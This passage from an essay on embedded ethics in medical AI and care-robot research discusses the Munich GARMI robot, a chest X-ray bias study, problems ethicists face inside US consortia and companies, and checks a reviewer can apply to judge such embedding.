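For the focus groups, the team wrote scenarios based on the Geriatronics Initiative's current research and gradually made them more extreme to see where people's judgments changed. Healthcare workers gave useful answers, but members of the public often strayed from the scenarios to talk about artificial general intelligence, superintelligence or robots replacing nurses entirely. This was a bigger setback for the roboticists, who wanted advice on design, than for the STS researchers, who found it interesting that media stories influenced people's imagination so strongly.

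People who would work next to the robot can probably give better advice on the details of its design. But the public participants reasonably asked whether care robots would replace nurses. That question was outside the scope of the study, which covered only robots that assist.

The recorder's value in a real dispute is also uncertain. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested their own recorder by having volunteers act out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the victim and the witnesses, compared their accounts with the recorded data and tried to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. Breuer and colleagues report no similar trial with GARMI. Such a trial could show whether nurses understand the display and whether it helps them to challenge an engineer's account.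 Even a clear display of forces may show only how hard the robot pushed, not whether the programmer or the caregiver made the mistake.

It is also unclear whether the recorder is still in use. TUM did not mention one when it presented the redesigned GARMI in January 2026. The robot is not yet ready for care facilities, so there is still time to include a recorder.

### The chest X-ray bias study

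In MedAIcine, an embedded researcher helped computer scientists measure bias in a type of medical AI. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, studied models that learn what healthy chest X-rays look like and give a high "anomaly score" to anything unusual. Developers can train these models using only healthy images, which hospitals have plenty of. But if few of the training images show women, a healthy woman's X-ray may get a high score, and she may undergo unnecessary tests.

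The team used three public datasets from the United States. For each comparison, it trained models on different mixtures of patients, such as 0% to 100% women, while keeping the total number of images the same. The test sets had equal numbers from each group, and half of the images showed disease. "Young" meant up to 31 years old and "old" meant 61 or over. The team could study race only in MIMIC-CXR, and only for Black and white patients, because there were too few images of other patients. It trained 1,560 models in total.

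| Dataset | Source | X-rays | Patients | Share of women in training that gave the most equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 371,110 | 65,079 | 80% |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 | 100% |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 224,316 | 65,240 | 70% |

To compare groups, Meissen and colleagues devised a measure called subgroup-AUROC. At every alarm threshold, they calculated the share of diseased images in the whole test population that the model caught, and the share of healthy images in one group that it wrongly flagged. The area under the resulting curve is the probability that a random diseased image from the whole population gets a higher anomaly score than a random healthy image from that group. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A low score for women therefore means too many false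 alarms among healthy women. It does not show whether the model misses more disease in women, because the diseased images come from the whole population.

A group's score rose almost in a straight line with its share of the training data. The correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. A developer can therefore train a model on each extreme, such as only men and only women, and estimate the scores for any mixture in between. The average error of these estimates was below 0.007.

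Even with groups of equal size, scores were higher for men than for women in all three datasets. In ChestX-ray14 they were 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Age had no consistent effect. In MIMIC-CXR, scores were 0.73 for young patients and 0.63 for old patients, but old patients had the higher scores in the other two datasets. With equal numbers of Black and white patients, the main model showed no significant difference by race.

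Raising the share of women in the training data made the scores more equal, partly by lowering men's scores. On average, going from only men to only women raised women's scores by about 0.09 and lowered men's by about 0.05. Whether a hospital should accept a worse model for men in order to treat both sexes equally is an ethical question, but the people who have to answer it can at least use these figures to estimate how much worse the model would be for men.

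The finding about older women comes from a separate experiment on MIMIC-CXR, in which the training data resembled the Boston hospital's mix of patients. Compared with young men, young women scored 0.042 lower and old men 0.068 lower. Old women scored about 0.15 lower, more than the 0.11 that the two gaps add up to.

Meissen and colleagues leave the cause open. A shortage of images probably does not explain it, because almost half of the images in MIMIC-CXR came from women and the average age was 60. Some groups may be harder for such a model to learn, or their diseases harder to detect. The labels may also be wrong, since software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and this method is least reliable for the oldest patients. If an old woman's X-ray shows disease but is labelled "healthy", a correct alarm counts as a false one. The result may not hold elsewhere, since performance in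 the other two datasets was better for old patients than for young ones when the training data was balanced.

Newer evidence supports the team's focus on false alarms but is a reason for caution about race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) covers 702,206 images from ten datasets. Within a single hospital, chest X-ray models that used the same threshold for everyone had different false alarm rates for different racial groups. AUROC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones, did not differ significantly by race.

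Svenja Breuer, an STS researcher, helped design the X-ray study and interpret the results, while Felix Meissen ran the experiments. She may have influenced the discussion of what "sex" and "race" mean in the data. The team could not find out in any detail how patients had got these labels, so it could not tell which social and biological differences the labels reflected. This uncertainty is a reason not to explain the gaps by anatomy alone.

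It is less clear that the study needed an embedded researcher. Computer scientists had already examined bias in other kinds of medical imaging models. Meissen and colleagues write that the embedded approach is helpful for problems like this one, but both papers they cite as support come from the Munich group. They also do not report any developer using their results to choose training data for a model that doctors will use.

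## Keeping critical distance and recognizing failure

Embedded researchers learn about a project from people who trust them, and may then have to criticize those people's work. Critical distance is the ability to question a project's aims and methods while belonging to it. Researchers who criticize too freely at the start may stop hearing about problems, but if they never criticize, they can make the project look more responsible than it is. Responsible Robotics ran this risk at the Munich trade fair, where visitors could easily have taken its members' presence for approval of the robots.

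An embedded researcher can lose critical distance without being threatened. The ethicists of 4D PICTURE warn in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* that working so close to research practice may leave more fundamental questions undiscussed, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on healthcare. A team can talk about privacy at every meeting without asking whether hospitals should depend on these companies, because no single project decides that.

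Breuer and colleagues collect similar complaints from earlier social scientists who worked with laboratories. One group called its relationship with the scientists "deceptive" because the group had to avoid raising problems openly. Others came under pressure to produce deliverables for grants and help commercialize the technology. In the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience program, the ethics and society researchers had trouble finding any way to influence the project's direction.

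### Can an ethicist do without power?

McLennan and colleagues want embedded ethicists to be free to question whether technology is the answer, but do not want them to govern its development. They concede that enforcement will probably be necessary at times to stop embedded ethics from turning into ethics washing, and they mention regulation, certification, ethics seals and voluntary measures.

These positions are compatible if different people do the two jobs, with an ethicist inside the team who has no power over it and a regulator or certifier outside who has that power. But the outsider needs to know what the team decided and why, and the ethicist is often the person who knows. If the ethicist reports to the regulator, the engineers have a reason to be careful around the ethicist. If not, the regulator has to rely on what the team chooses to disclose.

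The report on ethical issues that McLennan and colleagues recommend is probably the best solution, provided that the whole team writes it and everyone knows from the start who will read it. A seal that certifies only that a team has an ethicist would make matters worse, since a company could earn it by hiring one and ignoring them. A useful seal would depend on the contents of the report, including the advice that the team rejected. Voluntary measures enforce very little, because a company that wants only to appear ethical can choose the easiest ones.

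### Criticism from inside Responsible Robotics

Researchers who work closely with a project can still criticize it. In 2023, Svenja Breuer and other members of Responsible Robotics wrote that the Geriatronics Initiative's meetings with care workers aimed more at acceptance of the robots than at learning from the workers. This matters for design because a nurse whom the engineers hope to win over has little chance to tell them that they have misunderstood her job. It also matters for ethics washing because an embedded researcher who helps run such meetings is helping to win acceptance for the product.

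The critics also tried an alternative, a LEGO workshop with three roboticists and three nursing experts. The bricks presumably put the two groups on a more equal footing than a robot demonstration does, since engineers have no special authority on LEGO.

The reported changes are mostly in the attitudes of the project's own engineers, so it is unclear whether the Initiative now runs its meetings with care workers differently. The researchers were also freer to be critical because they had their own grant and professors. They criticized how engineers consulted care workers, and a host can accept that more easily than an objection to building care robots at all.

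### Two consortia in the United States

Evidence from outside Munich is less encouraging. The most detailed is a 2026 interview study of two large, federally funded US research consortia that work on AI in biomedicine and health. The study is part of an initiative that, according to Columbia University's *Leadership in the Equitable and Ethical Design of Science and Engineering*, evaluates earlier efforts to embed ethical and social research in science. The researchers chose consortia whose funders explicitly required an ethics component. They read the funding documents and interviewed 17 people for about an hour each. Each consortium had a coordinating center and several separate projects, with ethicists at both levels.

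The funders' requirements were vague. One call asked for "ethically sourced" data, and an ethicist told the interviewers that nobody knew what this meant. Some data scientists responded by treating ethics as a technical problem, such as how to remove bias from an algorithm. The ethicists also wanted to ask how people had collected the data, who had a say in it and whom the results might harm later. When they tried to join a discussion about privacy tools, the data collection team felt they were overstepping their role.

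Technical work on bias can be valuable, as the Munich chest X-ray study shows. The problem in the US consortia was that some data scientists thought ethics consisted only of technical work.

The study uses the word "widget-ization" for the way the consortia treated ethics teams as interchangeable parts. Some of the original teams had scored low in grant reviews. The funder replaced them with high-scoring teams from proposals it had not funded, so some projects had to work with ethicists they had never heard of. The new teams inherited aims they had not helped set. Ethicists also held office hours, but people usually asked technical questions and rarely ethical ones. The format is probably not to blame, since Jeantine Lunshof's office hours at the Wyss Institute are busy, but she had known some of the scientists for years.

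Funding made the problem worse because continued funding depended on data milestones, which gave the lead investigators a strong reason to put data first, while money for ethics often came late. One team wanted a community advisory council to comment on data collection but had no budget to seat it until a year later, when collection had already begun. In another dispute, partners wanted to discuss technical controls on the use of the data, but the lead investigator had already promised the funder that the data would be completely open.

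Even the better-integrated ethicists had to keep justifying their time. One team put aside its interview research to write a privacy statement before the consortium released its data. Embedding should make this kind of unplanned help possible, but the statement was not on the team's list of deliverables, and writing it took time away from the listed work.

Committed leaders could compensate for some of this. One interviewee stayed engaged because the project's leader made sure that colleagues heard and valued the ethicists, even when they did not understand the work. In another case, which involved no embedded ethicist, a data scientist led the ethics work through hackathons and said it had made the participants more inclined to activism. The long-term effect is unclear, but the case suggests that a good leader may sometimes matter more than having an embedded ethicist.

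The sample leans toward the ethicists. Eight of the 17 interviewees had expertise in ethics, and the data scientists among them worked on ethics-related projects. An engineer who never went to the office hours might have said that the ethicists had little to offer. Still, some of the most damaging details, such as the late council and the replaced teams, depend little on who describes them.

### Embedding in companies

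Burema, whose in-house post was at an academic institution, names conflict of interest as another challenge. The ethicist has to be an auditor, educator, researcher and collaborator at once. An auditor who finds a fault in something they helped to build has a reason to play it down. Burema suggests treating the job as ethnographic fieldwork, which means studying the institution while working in it and continually questioning one's own position. This may help an ethicist notice when loyalty affects their judgment, but it will not protect them if they object to something.

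Ethicists need more protection in a company. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes ethics workers at technology companies who take great personal risks when they raise a problem, especially if they come from marginalized backgrounds. Their work is hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganizations break up the relationships it depends on. Such reorganizations are a particular problem for embedded ethics, since Breuer and colleagues needed years to build trust even in a project with stable funding. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on the experience of 26 ethics professionals in industry, also finds that they have little power and an uncertain effect on products.

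A company can use the idea of embedding to justify cuts. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying that workers had moved "within the individual product teams". As described, this resembles what McLennan and colleagues call the gold standard. But an ethicist alone in a product team has no colleagues to back them in a dispute, and people outside the team may not notice if the engineers stop inviting them to meetings.

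Hereth and Wexler, in *Adapting Embedded Neuroethics for Private Neurotechnology Industry*, offer a way to describe such arrangements before anyone signs a contract. They compare forms of ethical collaboration on five points:

- how much the ethicist, the researchers and the organization value the relationship
- how closely the ethicist works with the team, and where
- what each side wants from it, and how far they have fixed this in advance
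- when the ethicist joins and how long they stay
- how independent the ethicist is, and whether they act as an authority, a peer or a subordinate

In Hereth and Wexler's account, an embedded ethicist is usually a peer rather than a highly independent authority. This is realistic, but a company's ethicist then needs some other source of protection. Their framework prepares for a pilot program in neurotechnology, so companies cannot yet use it to judge whether embedding works.

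A written right to publish is one protection. A contract could, for example, let the company remove narrowly defined trade secrets from the ethicist's reports but not veto the reports themselves.

A policy brief on the *Walking the Walk* research from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) argues that regulation could protect ethics workers and give company leaders a reason to take ethical issues seriously. McLennan and colleagues also concede that enforcement may be necessary. But government support is not always dependable. In 2025 the Trump administration ended research grants focused on social justice, including some for AI ethics initiatives.

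### When the team agrees but cannot act

Another objection, from some bioethicists, is that a team often cannot act on good advice, even if the engineers are sincere and the ethicist is free to speak. They argue that the problem comes from social, economic and political conditions that existed before the project. Incentives keep those conditions in place.

The Munich projects contain plausible examples of problems that discussion cannot solve. Neuroscientists may agree that someone needs to maintain a patient's brain implant after a trial ends, but have no budget for it. The chest X-ray team could not study most racial groups because the public datasets contained too few images from them.

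The bioethicists recommend that embedded ethicists learn from behavioral science how incentives work, so that they can encourage changes people are likely to adopt. This may help with incentives inside a team, such as when a supervisor rewards an engineer only for speed, but it seems inadequate when a hospital lacks the budget for a change. An embedded researcher can at least sort recommendations by who can carry them out and take those beyond the team to the funder, the hospital or the regulator, because the team may otherwise get credit for accepting advice that nobody can follow.

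### What the Munich group can reply

The Munich group could fairly say that the US consortia did not practice embedded ethics as it defines the term. Funding came late, aims were inherited, and ethicists waited for questions, all of which go against the group's guidance. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when a funder requires embedding without providing the conditions for it than of how embedding works when done well. But if the approach needs early money, patient funders and a sympathetic leader, it will work best in projects that already take ethics seriously, and least well where people most need it.

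Another reply is that distance has drawbacks too. An outside critic would probably not have known how the Geriatronics Initiative ran its meetings with care workers. After weighing both positions, the ethicists of 4D PICTURE favor a more embedded role for now, because the hard part of AI ethics is applying principles to actual research. Developers also seem to want help. Fantus et al. (2026) found that medical AI developers recognize ethical problems in their work but lack the training and institutional support to deal with them. However, a team that welcomes an ethicist may still ignore the advice.

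Breuer and colleagues also draw on scholars who think that collaborators do not need a shared goal. On this view, an engineer who wants a working robot and a social scientist who wants to question it can still do useful research together, and the tension between them can be productive. This responds well to the worry that embedded researchers must adopt their host's aims. It helps less when the two sides disagree about a decision, because one of them has to give way, usually the one without authority over the product.

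The group has also kept developing its methods. Willem and colleagues have been trying out ethical impact assessments and "maturity models", and have developed the embedded ethicist's role into an "ethics reference person" who leads detailed discussions within a project. Outsiders can more easily find and question a named person, but one who leads the discussions and belongs to the project faces the conflict of interest that Burema describes.

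### How good the evidence is

Most of what is known about embedded ethics comes from people who took part in it. Breuer and colleagues mention a common concern that such research shows little about its practical effects on science and technology. They wrote their account with roboticists, including Sami Haddadin, which is an improvement on accounts by ethicists alone. However, co-authors who have worked together for four years are unlikely to conclude that their collaboration wasn't worthwhile.

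Feedback from developers is mostly positive. In *Integrating ethics in digital mental healthcare technologies*, many developers valued the interviews that ethics researchers held with them, and others said the workshops made them think about aspects of their work they had never considered. The same ethics researchers reported this feedback, and developers may be polite to colleagues who ask whether they were helpful. Developers may also think about new aspects of their work without changing the product.

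*From an ethics 'side dish' to 'your modus operandi'* (Tubig, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with researchers from a US neural engineering center that had worked with ethicists for ten years. It discusses how scientists developed their own capacity for ethics and how hard the researchers thought it was to measure whether the ethics work was effective. Sara Goering, whose group did much of that work, is a co-author. If people who spent up to a decade in such a program find its effects hard to measure, a three-year project should not promise its funder a measured result without planning how to measure it.

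No published study appears to compare a medical AI project that had embedded researchers with a similar project that did not. Such a comparison would be difficult because there are few projects and they differ in many ways. But a funder with a dozen similar projects could place embedded researchers in half of them and have outsiders compare the design decisions and later problems. For a single project, a cheaper option would be to have an independent interviewer talk to its engineers, including those who stopped coming to the meetings.

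### Signs that an outsider can check

Until there are better evaluations, a funder or reviewer has to judge from the way a project works. The cases suggest some questions to ask:

| Question | Encouraging case | Warning case |
|---|---|---|
| Did money for ethics arrive while the team could still change its plans? | Responsible Robotics had its own grant and began during work on GARMI's first prototype | A US team could not seat its community council until data collection had begun |
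| Could the project replace its ethicist without changing anything else? | METHAD's ethicist helped to choose the algorithm's moral framework and variables | A US funder swapped ethics teams between projects and dropped their research plans |
| Do people bring the ethicist ethical questions? | Lunshof's office hours have lasted more than three hours | Visitors to a US team's office hours asked mostly technical questions |
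| Can the researcher criticize the project in public? | Members of Responsible Robotics published their criticism of the host's meetings with care workers | Google fired Timnit Gebru as she was trying to publish a critical paper, according to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* |
| Is there time for problems that nobody planned for? | Responsible Robotics worked out its members' roles as the project went along | A US team took the hours for a privacy statement from its required work |
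| Can the team point to something that it changed? | GARMI's engineers built a data recorder, and the DR-AI team published a model card | Some US data scientists counted removing bias from an algorithm as the whole of ethics |

A project can fail one of these tests for innocent reasons. Responsible Robotics, for example, started two years after its host, and a young project may have nothing to show yet. The question about replacing the ethicist is probably the hardest to answer with a prepared statement. A reviewer can put it to an engineer instead of the project leader, and ask for one decision that would have gone differently without the ethicist. The reviewer can then ask the ethicist for one piece of advice the team rejected, and compare the ethicist's and the engineer's accounts of why.
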